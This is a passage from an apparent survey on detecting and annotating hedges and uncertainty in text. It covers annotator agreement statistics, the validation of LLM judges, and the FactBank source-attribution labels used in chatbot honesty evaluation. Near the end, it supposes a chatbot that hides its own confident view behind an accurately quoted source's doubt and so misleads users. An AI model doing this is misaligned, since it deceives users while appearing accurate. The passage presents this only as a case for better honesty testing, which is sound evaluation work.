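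Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, raised the Wikipedia score to 70.2. They found this score by trying all their networks on the test set, which tends to overstate the best one's performance, but a network they had selected beforehand still scored 69.7. RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, reached only 60.3 before it began to overfit, as measured on sentences held back from the training set.

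They also trained a network that was given only the part of speech of each word, such as "noun" or "adverb". It scored 55.7 on the test set, which would have put it sixth in 2010, so a program can get a middling score on this test without any information about what the hedges mean. This may be because the annotators counted many superlatives as weasels, and superlatives have their own part-of-speech tag.

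In *Resolving the Scope of Speculation and Negation using Transformer-Based Architectures*, Britto and Khandelwal (2020) tested RoBERTa and two similar models, BERT and XLNet, on new kinds of text. After training on BioScope's abstracts, the three models found cues in other BioScope abstracts with an F1 between 90 and 94. On the reviews in the SFU Review Corpus, they scored between 11 and 35. XLNet scored highest on the abstracts (93.7) and lowest on the reviews (10.8).

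Models trained on the reviews scored between 89 and 93, so the reviews weren't especially difficult. Some of the drop may come from differences in the labels, because separate teams annotated the two collections. Training on both collections helped BERT a great deal. It scored 92.4 on abstracts and 90.2 on reviews, but XLNet still scored only 64.3 on reviews.

Scope detection transferred to new kinds of text better than cue detection did. When the researchers gave XLNet the cue's location, its F1 for the words in the scope was 97.9 on abstracts and 74.8 on reviews. Szarvas and colleagues had expected a similar result, because the grammar that links a hedge to its claim varies less between kinds of text than the vocabulary does.

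Current language models are far more capable than these three and can follow written guidelines, so they probably wouldn't fail as badly on reviews. But they could still define hedging differently than the evaluator does, and a good score on biology abstracts wouldn't reveal that.

### Checking a detector on chatbot answers

Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether scientists hedge more than journalists when they write about genetically modified food. They rebuilt Georgescul's program, trained it on the competition's data and planned to run it on 648 scientific abstracts and 928 newspaper articles. But when they tested it on 200 sentences from these texts that they had labelled by hand, it was not accurate enough. Without this test, they could easily have published a difference between scientists and journalists that came from the program's errors.

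The hand labels were too few to answer the original question. Both annotators agreed on 78 sentences from newspapers and 75 from abstracts. They labeled 28% of those newspaper sentences and 20% of those abstract sentences as uncertain, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The abstracts contributed 15 uncertain sentences, and a sample this small also gives only a rough estimate of a detector's recall. If a detector found 12 of the 15, its measured recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 55% to 93%. If it found 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to 71% to 87%.

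For a chatbot that hedges one sentence in ten, an evaluator would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen sentences to find 100 hedged ones. Comparing two such chatbots would require about 1,000 random sentences from each. Labelling only the sentences that the detector flags would take less work, but it would measure only the detector's precision, not its recall.

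## How far human annotators agree

Hand-labelled sentences are a good test of a hedge detector only if another careful person would label them much the same way. To check this, researchers have two or more annotators label the same text independently.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The table below shows how Marc Light and Vladimir Leontiev labelled the 531 gene-regulation sentences from Light and colleagues.

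| | Leontiev: speculative | Leontiev: definite |
|---|---|---|
| Light: speculative | 52 | 24 |
| Light: definite | 15 | 440 |

Light and Leontiev gave the same label to 492 sentences, or 92.7%. Much of this agreement could have come from chance, because most of the sentences were definite. Light called 14.3% of the sentences speculative and Leontiev 12.6%. If each had assigned his labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "speculative" for 1.8% of the sentences (0.143 × 0.126) and "definite" for 74.9% (0.857 × 0.874), so they would have agreed on 76.7%.

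Kappa corrects for this. It is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For this table, kappa is (0.9266 − 0.7668) / (1 − 0.7668), or about 0.685, which the paper gives as 0.68. Chance would produce about 407 agreements in the 531 sentences, and the annotators reached 85 more out of a possible 124. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Light and colleagues describe values between 0.6 and 0.8 as encouraging but not outstanding. With a sample of this size, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.78.

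Kappa also depends on how common hedges are. Two of the paper's authors, Xin Ying Qiu and Padmini Srinivasan, labelled the last two sentences of 100 abstracts about Crohn's disease. Their raw agreement was 92.9%, slightly higher than Light and Leontiev's, but their kappa was only 0.63. They found fewer speculative sentences, so chance agreement was higher, at 81%.

### High and low speculation

The annotators also graded each speculative sentence as high or low, depending on how big a leap it made from the results. Of the 52 sentences that both Light and Leontiev called speculative, they both graded 5 as high and 26 as low, and they disagreed on the other 21.

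They therefore agreed on 31 of the 52, or 60%. Light graded 16 of these sentences as high and Leontiev 15, so chance alone would give about 30 agreements. Kappa is 0.03, and although a sample of 52 makes that estimate imprecise, the top of the plausible range is only about 0.35.

In the study by Light and colleagues, the two annotators could tell speculative sentences from definite ones fairly well but could hardly tell high from low speculation. The kappa for all three labels together was 0.53, which indicates moderate agreement overall but doesn't show this difference.

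### Oversights, and a kappa that is too high

Medlock and Briscoe had two people label their six fruit-fly papers. One was an author of the study and the other was a genetics expert who had not helped write the guidelines. When the researchers looked at the disagreements, most turned out to be clear hedges that one annotator had simply missed. They corrected these and calculated agreement again:

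| | F1 of one annotator against the other | Kappa, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.829 | 0.934 |
| Oversights corrected | 0.965 | 0.985 |

The second column can't be kappa. Let *a* be the number of sentences that both annotators call speculative, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them does, and *d* the number that neither does. Then:

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / (*d*(2*a* + *b* + *c*) + *b*(*a* + *b*) + *c*(*a* + *c*))

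Kappa can never be higher than F1 for the same two-by-two table. The *bc* in the numerator of the kappa formula and the last two terms of the denominator can only lower kappa, and without them *d* cancels and the formula becomes F1. For Light and Leontiev, for example, F1 was 0.73 and kappa was 0.68.

The second column may give raw agreement, which seems a more likely explanation than swapped column headings. If so, the annotators originally flagged about 19% of the sentences as speculative, and 22% after the corrections. Those figures are close to the 25% in the published test set, though not an exact match. If the headings were swapped, so that F1 was 0.934 and kappa 0.829, about 61% of the sentences would have to be speculative (assuming that both annotators flagged about the same number).

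On this reading, the annotators first disagreed on about 102 of the 1,537 sentences and still disagreed on about 23 after fixing oversights. Kappa would have risen from roughly 0.79 to 0.96. Medlock and Briscoe point out that the corrected labels are no longer independent, so they treat the two rows as lower and upper bounds on the true agreement.

### Agreement on cues and scopes in BioScope

For BioScope, Vincze and colleagues had two linguistics students mark every hedge cue and its scope. They measured agreement by treating one student's labels as the gold standard and calculating the other's F1. They didn't use kappa, which would need a count of the words and phrases that neither student marked.

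| | Radiology reports | Biology abstracts | Full biology papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation cues | 84.0 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| Full scopes, where the cues matched | 81.9 | 76.7 | 62.5 |
| Cue and scope both the same | 68.8 | 60.7 | 48.5 |

The last row is the product of the other two. Multiplying them makes sense because Vincze and colleagues compared scopes only for cues that both students had marked, as they explain on the corpus's web page. So in full papers, the students marked the same cue with the same scope less than half the time.

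The students' labels largely determined the gold standard. Veronika Vincze, the chief annotator, reviewed only the cases where they disagreed, and everything they agreed on went in automatically. This helps explain why their agreement with the gold standard looks much better than their agreement with each other. For cues in full papers, one student scored 90.8 against the gold standard and the other scored 81.5.

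Settling the two students' disagreements would have raised their scores against the final labels even if Vincze had done it by tossing a coin. Suppose each student marked 100 cues and they shared 77.6 of them, which gives the F1 of 77.6. Coin tosses on the remaining cases would have given each student about 11 more matches and a score of about 89. The actual scores average 86, so they can't show that the labels are right. The gap between the two students' scores suggests that Vincze usually sided with the one who, according to the paper, had more experience of analysing scientific texts.

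The researchers checked for errors in the unreviewed labels that both students had agreed on. They compared random samples of these labels with Vincze's own, and the match was 99.6% for speculation cues and 98.9% for full scopes. The agreed labels therefore seem to follow the guidelines well. But Vincze had written the guidelines and trained both students, so the check couldn't reveal a mistake that all three shared.

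### People compared with the best programs

The best programs in the CoNLL-2010 competition appear to have been about as good as people. The table compares the programs' F1 scores on biology papers with the students' results on full papers.

| | One student against the other | Less experienced student against gold | More experienced student against gold | Best program against gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
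| Exact cues | 77.6 | 81.5 | 90.8 | 81.3 |
| Exact cues with exact scopes | 48.5 | 54.4 | 81.4 | 57.3 |

The best programs did about as well as the less experienced student when compared using the middle two columns. Even this comparison favors the students, because their labels helped to create the gold standard they were scored against. The first and last columns alone make the programs look better than the annotators, but that comparison is less fair. The programs had learned from labels that Vincze had already settled, so they could pick up her preferences, while the students had to work from the guidelines.

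The competition's test papers also weren't among the nine that the students labelled, and its scoring rules were slightly different. The table doesn't show whether a program was better or worse than a person, but it does show that an F1 of 57 for scopes is less poor than it sounds.

### Twelve annotators and 101 sentences

With only two annotators, it's hard to know whether a disagreement is typical. Wilbur, Rzhetsky and Shatkay (2006), in *New directions in biomedical text annotation*, had twelve people label 101 sentences from ten research articles. Three were the authors, who had spent over a year developing the guidelines. The other nine were graduate students in the sciences, who received only the guidelines and some examples.

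The annotators rated certainty from 0, for an explicit statement that something is unknown, to 3, for complete certainty. They could split a sentence into fragments and rate each one if the certainty changed partway through.

When two of the paper's authors split a sentence into the same number of fragments, their certainty ratings matched 79% to 86% of the time. Wilbur and colleagues chose not to report kappa, partly because its values aren't comparable across datasets and partly because it was unclear what random splitting would look like. Their published counts allow a rough estimate. They gave most fragments a 3, so they would have agreed on about 60% to 70% by chance, which puts kappa at around 0.5.

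The annotators also differed in how much hedging they found. One student rated about 8% of fragments as less than completely certain, while another rated 32% that way. The three authors' figures were about 20%, 17% and 30%. An evaluator relying on one annotator could therefore have reported a hedging rate four times as high as an evaluator relying on another, even with the same sentences and guidelines.

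Wilbur and colleagues found that four of the nine students did much worse than the rest, and concluded that projects need careful quality control. But these four also split the most sentences, and the scoring rule gave annotators no credit for any label on a sentence they split differently from the others. Some of the four may have judged certainty well but disagreed with the others about where one claim ended and the next began.

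### Why annotators disagree

Oversight is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix, because an annotator who missed a "might" will usually admit it when someone points it out. Oversights seem to account for more than three quarters of the disagreements in Medlock and Briscoe's data, so rechecking the disputed sentences is worth the time.

Rereading a sentence doesn't settle disagreements caused by unclear guidelines. However carefully Light and Leontiev read a sentence, they had no rule for how big a leap counted as high speculation. The BioScope team changed its guidelines several times as the students ran into new problems. This probably improved the later labels, but some of the earlier disagreements may have arisen because the relevant rules hadn't been written yet.

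People can also misunderstand a question that seems clear. Scott, Barone and Koeling, in *Corpus Annotation as a Scientific Task*, showed 122 people 108 hedged sentences from BioScope's radiology reports and asked how likely the doctor thought the condition was. One participant answered 100% for every sentence of the form "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary disease", apparently rating how sure the doctor was rather than how likely the disease was. In a study with two annotators, one such person would ruin the agreement score, and the researchers might attribute the disagreement to the text.

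Annotators' expertise also matters, and it can be of different kinds. BioScope's more experienced student had practice in analysing scientific prose. Scott and colleagues found that medically trained participants took the same hedges to express a somewhat greater likelihood than other participants did. Even this small difference makes doctors a poor choice of annotator for finding out how patients will read a chatbot's answer, though they are a good choice if the answer is meant for doctors.

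Sometimes the text itself is ambiguous. Light and colleagues give the example of "To date, we find that", which introduces a claim that different kinds of cell damage trigger distinct signalling pathways. "To date" may be a warning that later work could find otherwise, or only a note of when the finding was made. More training wouldn't help an annotator decide, because the author may not have had either meaning clearly in mind.

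Careful people who understand the question can still read the same words differently. Each participant in Scott and colleagues' study rated six sentences for each of 18 hedges. Among native speakers of British or American English, one person's ratings for the same hedge had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points, while the participants' average ratings for a hedge had a standard deviation of 9.0 points. Averaging six ratings should reduce a person's random variation to about 3 points, so most of the 9 points must come from lasting differences between people.

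Scott and colleagues consider this good agreement, and 9 points is less than one step on their 11-point scale. But they had first removed sentences with several hedges or with alternatives such as "viral or reactive", which left 313 of the original 855. Sorting ratings into categories also exaggerates small differences. Two readers who put a claim at 48% and 53% almost agree, but they count as disagreeing completely if "low" and "high" are divided at 50%.

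### One label or all of them

Most older projects ended with a single label for each sentence or cue. This suits a gene database, because a curator has to either enter "XfK89 inhibits Felin-9" as a fact or leave it out. A single label also makes programs easy to score, and adjudication, in which someone settles the disagreements, removes oversights. If the guidelines exclude "can also have functions" as a hedge, an annotator who marks it has made a mistake, and there is no reason to preserve that label as an alternative view.

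The argument for keeping every annotator's label is strongest when the question is how readers interpret a sentence. Suppose 70% of readers take the "To date" sentence as definite and 30% take it as speculative. An adjudicated label of "definite" would misrepresent how the other 30% read it. If a chatbot wrote the sentence to signal doubt, 70% of its users would miss the signal, and a single label of "speculative" would hide that.

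Researchers can combine the two approaches by first letting annotators correct their oversights, then publishing the remaining votes alongside the adjudicated label. People who need one answer can use the label, while those who study readers can use the votes. If researchers publish only the adjudicated labels, nobody can recover the votes later.

Disagreement among readers also affects how to interpret a program's score. In the example, where readers split 70% to 30%, two readers chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random reader 70% of the time. That is more often than readers agree with each other, even though the program's answers don't show that 30% of them read the sentence differently.

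### When a language model may replace an annotator

Chatbot evaluators now mostly use language models to label hedges, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. These models are annotators too, so evaluators have to show that the models' labels are as good as a person's.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a statistical test that leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person did. Results for summaries rated by three people show why a human baseline matters. GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with the human ratings for consistency (0.62) than for coherence (0.47), but it passed the comparison with all three annotators on coherence and with none of them on consistency. Presumably the annotators agreed with each other much more about consistency,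 so the model had to match them more closely to pass.

That test requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their method works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of items and, for each one, a few of its human labels, such as three.
2. Calculate how well these labels agree, corrected for chance. (They use Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators.)
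3. Replace one of the human labels for each item with the model's label and calculate the agreement again.
4. Repeat this many times. The model passes if agreement stays the same, rises, or falls by no more than a small margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

By default, the margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56.

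Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Using the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised that to 95 (47%), although part of the increase may come from having five chances to pass. The datasets include images, audio and video as well as text, so these pass rates aren't specific to hedging, but they do show that an evaluator can't assume a model is reliable.

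The test checks only whether the model preserves what the annotators have in common. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass even if it disagrees with a smaller group of annotators, such as those with a particular background, and suggest running the test separately for each group. They also recommend using it only if human agreement is at least 0.2. Light and Leontiev's figure of 0.03 for high and low speculation is far below that, so there would be hardly any shared judgment for a model to preserve.

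### Tests of judges on uncertainty

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether AI agents that had run into conflicting evidence admitted any remaining uncertainty in their final answers. Three people labelled 50 of these answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 85.3% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.63. GPT-5 matched the majority label on only 72.0%.

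With three annotators and two possible labels, an average agreement of 85.3% means that the annotators were unanimous on 39 answers and split on 11. GPT-5 differed from the majority on 14 answers. At most 11 of those were split answers, so GPT-5 contradicted all three annotators at least three times, and ambiguous answers can't explain all of its errors.

A second question was whether the agent had noticed the conflict while working. The annotators agreed 76.0% of the time (kappa 0.49), and GPT-5 matched their majority 70.0% of the time. The annotators split on 18 items and GPT-5 differed from the majority on 15, so all 15 could be items that the annotators also found hard.

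Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with two judge models from other companies, and the three agreed closely on both questions, with Gwet's AC1 between 0.82 and 0.92. These values aren't directly comparable with the annotators' 0.63, because AC1 corrects for chance differently from kappa and often gives higher values when one label is much more common. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they may have learned similar habits from similar training data, just as BioScope's students learned the same rules from Vincze.

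In two other studies, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how models respond when a user disagrees with them, reports a kappa of 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which examines whether a model held its position or gave in, reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people and between 0.405 and 0.469 between the judge and a person. Both papers conclude that the distinctions are hard for anyone, and the second adds that most disagreements were about partial surrender, the middle category.

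A judge may not be a safe replacement for human annotators even if its kappa with them equals their kappa with each other. The human baseline in *Beyond Social Pressure* comes from only 30 items, so the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The judge's errors may also lean in one direction. Suppose two people disagree on 100 of 1,000 answers, and each marks a hedge the other doesn't in 50 of them. They will report the same overall rate of hedging. If a judge also disagrees with a person on 100 answers, but always because it marks a hedge where the person doesn't, its rate will be 10 percentage points higher than the person's, even though raw agreement is 90% in both cases.

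### Judges that score how confident a sentence sounds

Some evaluators ask the judge for a number instead of a label. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* had eight models rate how decisive 800 texts sounded and compared the models' ratings with average human ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, with Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest. More capable models weren't necessarily better, as GPT-5 scored 0.55 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.64.

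Correlation measures whether the judge puts the texts in roughly the right order. A judge that rated every text 20 points too confident could still have a perfect correlation, but it would make a well-calibrated chatbot look overconfident. GPT-4o had the third-highest correlation of the eight judges but the largest squared error, almost three times that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In the same study, two researchers judged whether short answers contradicted each other. Their agreement was 0.98 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the judge model was right 98% of the time. So a model can be excellent at judging contradictions but mediocre at judging how confident a sentence sounds, and an evaluator who uses one model for both tasks needs to validate it separately for each.

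The best judge and prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) reached correlations of 0.665 and 0.643 with people's average ratings of hedges, depending on how the correlation was calculated. A group of models in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reached 0.85, but on a different set of statements, taken from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), so the result doesn't show that a group of judges is better than one. The 2026 paper also cites tiny p-values as confirmation that the models reliably reproduce human perception. Those p-values only rule out there being no relationship at all between the models' scores and the human ratings, which nobody would have expected.

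All of these comparisons use the average of several people's ratings, and the reported results don't include the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the others'. Without that number, we can't tell whether 0.68 is poor or close to the best anyone could do.

### What a study should report

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives the best report of a judge's accuracy among these studies. The judge decided whether a model's text mentioned misleading information the model had received. Without seeing the judge's answers, a person labelled 100 random items, none of which had been used to write the instructions. Raw agreement between the person and the judge was 97%, with a kappa of 0.94 (range 0.85 to 1.00) and an AC1 of 0.94. The paper also includes the full table of judge labels against human labels for each of the two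 kinds of misleading information.

All three of the judge's errors were on items with misleading evidence and went in the same direction, which is visible in those tables but not in the summary figures. The person found 14 silent texts among 55, and the judge recognised only 11 of them, so the judge's labels give a silence rate of 20% instead of 25%. Readers who have the table can correct for this. The study's main weakness is that only one person labelled the sample, so there is no agreement between humans to compare with the judge's.

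A second annotator would solve that problem if both annotators had the same items, text and instructions as the judge. The study should report how well the annotators agreed before they discussed the items, and compare that with how well the judge agrees with each of them. Comparing the judge with the majority vote is also useful, but it makes the judge look better than comparing it with individuals does, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes.

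Somebody other than a tool's developer should choose and label the test sentences. *FACTWASH* (2026) is a tool that detects when an AI rewrite turns hearsay into fact. Its developer first tested it on examples they had written and labelled themselves, and on four occasions these examples made the tool look better than it was. The developer then tested it on texts that independent annotators had labelled for other purposes, including one of the older collections of hedge cues.

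A judge and a person labelling chatbot answers will probably agree almost every time on whether an answer contains "I'm an AI and can make mistakes", but much less often on whether "That might not be quite right" expresses doubt or politeness. If a study combines disclaimers, advice, refusals and doubts about a claim into a single "hedged" label, the easy cases can produce a high kappa even if the judge is bad at recognising doubt. Reporting agreement separately for each category would reveal this.

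## Whose doubt a sentence expresses

Two annotators will easily agree that "may" is a hedge in "The minister says the bridge may be unsafe", but the doubt it expresses is the minister's. The writer is sure that the minister said this and gives no opinion about the bridge. If a chatbot's answer contains this sentence, an evaluator who only looks for hedges could mistake the minister's doubt for the chatbot's.

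### How FactBank separates the minister from the writer

Sauri and Pustejovsky built FactBank to keep different sources' views of an event apart by labeling each source's view separately. An event can also be a state, such as being unsafe. The writer is a source for every event in the text, and words such as "say", "believe" and "know" introduce other sources.

Each label combines the source's degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) with a polarity (the event did or did not happen). If the source doesn't know or doesn't commit to a view, the label is "uncommitted".

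Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, sets out a procedure that works like this for the bridge:

1. Restate the event as a plain positive statement, without "may" or "not". Here that gives "The bridge is unsafe".
2. List the sources. One is the writer and the other is the minister, whose view we know only through the writer.
3. For each source, test which continuations would make sense. The minister could add "but it probably isn't" without contradicting herself, so she considers the danger possible. If she had said "probably unsafe", she couldn't add that. The writer could continue with either "and it is" or "but it isn't", so the writer is uncommitted.

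The saying is an event too, and the full result has three labels:

| Event | Source | Label | FactBank's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister says it | the writer | certain | CT+ |
| The bridge is unsafe | the minister, according to the writer | possible | PS+ |
| The bridge is unsafe | the writer | uncommitted | Uu |

Small changes in wording can change either person's label. The next table applies Saurí's rules to other sentences about the same bridge.

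| Sentence | Minister: is it unsafe? | Writer: is it unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge may be unsafe." | | possible |
| "The minister says the bridge is unsafe." | certain | uncommitted |
| "The minister knows the bridge is unsafe." | certain | certain |
| "The minister doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe." | uncommitted | certain |
| "The bridge is reportedly unsafe." | | uncommitted |
| "The bridge is apparently unsafe." | | probable |

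"Know" commits both the minister and the writer to the claim, because nobody can know something false. In the fourth sentence, the writer is sure that the bridge is unsafe, but the minister is unaware of it. "Reportedly" only attributes a claim to somebody else, while "apparently" also suggests that the writer finds it likely.

Sources can also quote each other, as in "A journalist reports that the minister says the bridge may be unsafe". Here the writer can't vouch that the minister said this. Under Saurí's rules, only the minister as quoted by the journalist considers the danger possible. The writer and the journalist are both uncommitted about the bridge, and the writer is also uncommitted about what the minister thinks. A chatbot that searches the web is often in the writer's position, since it may know a minister's view only from a news article.

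Saurí told annotators to treat all sources as equally reliable and to ignore what they knew about the world. One of her examples pairs "Experts say China is not able to contain bird flu" with a sentence in which China says it can. The writer is uncommitted in both sentences, even though a reader might trust the experts more.

*Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) counts 13,460 labels for 9,472 events in FactBank's news reports. About 34% of the labels are "uncommitted" and only 5% are "probable" or "possible". Some of the uncommitted labels come from plans and conditions rather than from quoting other people. Even so, someone who searched these reports only for words like "may" and "probably" would miss most of the claims the writers did not vouch for.

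The label "uncommitted" is too broad for a test of honesty because it covers both saying that you don't know and giving no view of your own. A chatbot that writes "I don't know whether the bridge is unsafe" gets the same label as one that only quotes the minister. Only the first makes a claim about its own knowledge, and that claim may be false.

### What readers conclude from a quoted claim

De Marneffe and colleagues studied how ordinary readers would label the same events if they could use their knowledge of the world. They recruited 177 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to read 642 sentences from FactBank. Ten people read each sentence and judged whether the event had happened or would happen. They chose from the same degrees of certainty as FactBank's annotators but received very loose instructions.

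At least six of the ten readers chose the same label for 500 of the sentences. The table compares those majority choices with FactBank's label for the writer. It leaves out seven sentences about events that probably or possibly did not happen.

| FactBank's label for the writer | Sentences | Readers chose the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly happened | 56 | 54 |
| Probably happened | 69 | 63 |
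| Possibly happened | 59 | 55 |
| Certainly did not happen | 153 | 146 |
| Uncommitted | 156 | 21 |

The readers nearly always agreed with the experts except when the experts had labelled the writer uncommitted. In 94 of those 156 cases (60%), the readers were sure that the event had happened. In 12 they were sure that it had not, and in 29 they thought that it probably or possibly had or had not.

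A news report said that a company's chief financial officer had resigned, and attributed this to the company with "the company said". All ten readers took the resignation as certain, but FactBank's annotators had marked the writer as uncommitted on whether it happened. The readers presumably reasoned that a company would know about such a resignation and have little reason to lie about it.

Another of the sentences closely resembles the one about the bridge. In a report from the 1991 Gulf War, military officials said that the number of Iraqi prisoners "may have climbed above 8,000". Seven readers considered this possible, three considered it probable, and none chose "unknown", although the writer had only quoted the officials. Most people who read "the minister says the bridge may be unsafe" would probably also conclude that the bridge may be unsafe.

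Readers' world knowledge also affected how they interpreted the same hedge cue. When a sentence stated that computers with a new chip "are expected to" reach the market early the next year, all ten readers considered this probable. When another stated that a brewer's market share "is expected to" grow to 42.5%, six considered it only possible, three probable and one certain. De Marneffe and colleagues suggest that readers had different expectations about the two kinds of forecast. FactBank's annotators marked both as probable because the wording was the same.

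FactBank's labels record what the writer committed to, while the readers judged what had happened, so these results don't show that readers misunderstood the writers. A reader who believes that the finance chief resigned may be trusting the company rather than the journalist. The comparison leaves out 142 sentences on which fewer than six readers agreed, and de Marneffe and colleagues argue for keeping the whole distribution of labels in such cases.

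The sentences all came from news reports, in which most quoted statements are true. De Marneffe and colleagues warn that readers might react differently to blogs, and the same caution applies to chatbots. A user who distrusts a chatbot may doubt that the minister said anything.

A program can match labels like these without using the knowledge readers rely on. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, found that the language model BERT scored well on most collections of such labels by exploiting common surface patterns. It failed on sentences that required working out what the speaker meant from context. Current models are much more capable, but an evaluator who uses one to decide whose doubt a sentence expresses should also test it on some sentences where the usual patterns give the wrong answer.

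### The model's doubt, a source's doubt and nobody's

In a test of honesty, the right comparison depends on whose doubt the sentence expresses:

| Whose doubt | Example in a chatbot's answer | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | "I think the bridge is unsafe." | the model's internal confidence |
| A named source's | "The minister says the bridge may be unsafe." | what the minister said |
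| Nobody's in particular | "There are concerns that the bridge is unsafe." | nothing, until someone finds out who is concerned |

In FactBank, "I think" introduces a source, just as "the minister says" does, but the source is the speaker. Saurí labels "I think it's not going to change" as "probably not" for the speaker.

The third kind of doubt is close to a weasel word. Szarvas and colleagues put events with a generic source, such as an unnamed "everybody", in the same class. But an unnamed source doesn't always mean that the speaker is uncommitted. For "It is expected that the work will finish in April", Saurí assumes by default that both the speaker and the unnamed people consider an April finish probable. An evaluator would therefore have some reason to compare this sentence with the model's internal confidence, but wouldn't have the same reason to do so for "The work will reportedly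 finish in April".

*Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) describes a system that doesn't separate these kinds of doubt. A language model reads the title and abstract of a medical paper, decides whether the paper belongs in a review of the research, and gives a short reason. The system sends the decision back for a second look if the model reports low or medium confidence, or if its response contains any of ten expressions such as "might", "unclear" and "possibly". Suppose the model is confident that a paper belongs in the review and explains that the paper's authors think the drug might reduce pain. The authors' "might" would trigger a second look. This does little harm when it only leads to some extra checking, but the same rule would be a poor measure of how often the model is unsure.

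The opposite error is more serious for honesty. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge is safe, and the model's repeated answers show about 95% confidence that it is. The model replies only, "The minister says the bridge may be unsafe", quoting the minister accurately. Under FactBank's rules, the model has expressed no view of its own, so the reply doesn't conflict with its confidence. But by the readers' standard, the reply leaves the user believing that the bridge may well be unsafe, despite the model's confidence that it is safe.

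Neither standard is enough by itself. If an evaluator uses only FactBank's, a model can avoid responsibility for any claim by quoting someone who makes it. A model that accurately reports both sides of a dispute could appear to contradict itself if the evaluator uses only the readers' standard. A better test would record who makes each claim, check the quotation, and then ask the model directly whether the bridge is safe. If the model's answer differs from what readers conclude from the quotation, the model has probably misled them, even though the quotation was accurate.

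### Why a dropped hedge misreports the source

Summaries are easier to check, because the evaluator has the original text and doesn't need to know what the model believes. Suppose an engineer writes in a report that a bridge may be unsafe, and a chatbot's summary reads "The engineer found that the bridge is unsafe". The summary misreports what the engineer wrote, even if inspectors discover a crack a month later and close the bridge.

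The bridge was unsafe, but the summary was still wrong about the engineer. In FactBank's terms, it changed her label from "possible" to "certain", and the crack has no effect on what she wrote. A council official who reads the summary may think the engineer has already established the danger and see no need for the inspection that could confirm it. If the inspectors had found nothing wrong, people might have blamed her for a false alarm, though she had only called the danger possible.

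This applies even if the summary doesn't mention the engineer. Under the heading "Summary of the engineer's report", readers will take "The bridge is unsafe" as her conclusion. If the model has information about the crack, it can describe both the report and the bridge accurately by writing that the engineer thought the bridge might be unsafe and that inspectors later confirmed that it was.

A summary can also keep a hedge but omit its source. If a chatbot shortens "The minister says the bridge may be unsafe" to "The bridge may be unsafe", the number of hedges stays the same, but the doubt now seems to be the chatbot's own. An evaluator therefore has to match each claim in the summary with its counterpart in the original and compare both the certainty and the source.

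A mismatch shows that the summary is inaccurate, not that the model was dishonest. The model may have misread the hedge or removed it to save words.

### Hedges lost and added in summaries

Du and colleagues found that models turned many uncertain clinical findings into flat assertions but rarely made findings less certain. With plain instructions, this happened to only 1% to 2% of the findings that the models kept.

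However, the benchmark can't show how often models add hedges to definite findings. Its five levels run from "certainly absent" through "probable" and "possible" to findings that a doctor only wants to check for. It has no level for "certainly present", because the researchers collected only findings that came with a word of doubt or denial. If a doctor wrote "pneumonia" and the model changed it to "possible pneumonia", the benchmark would miss the change.

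When Du and colleagues explicitly told the models to preserve uncertainty, summaries for clinicians kept the original level of uncertainty for 56% to 63% of the findings they included, but versions rewritten for patients kept it for only 43% to 48%. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The benchmark's list has 91 expressions of doubt or denial, most typical of medical notes. If the scoring relied on the same list, a plain phrase such as "we can't tell yet" could count as a lost hedge.

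The models also left out many findings, keeping between 33% and 55% of them when given plain instructions. A summary has to leave things out, but an evaluator should report the share of findings kept separately, since a model could avoid misreporting hedges by omitting every uncertain finding. A standard measure of text similarity gave scores of around 82% in all conditions, so it didn't show how much the certainty had changed.

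*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examines transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Shortening the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal hedges became relatively more prominent, but any increase in them was smaller than the loss of conversational ones. Removing a conversational hedge may not always remove information, because speakers also hesitate when choosing their words. The researchers measured rates of hedging rather than following individual claims, so their results don't show which claims lost an expression of doubt.

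### Conclusions broader than the evidence in the source

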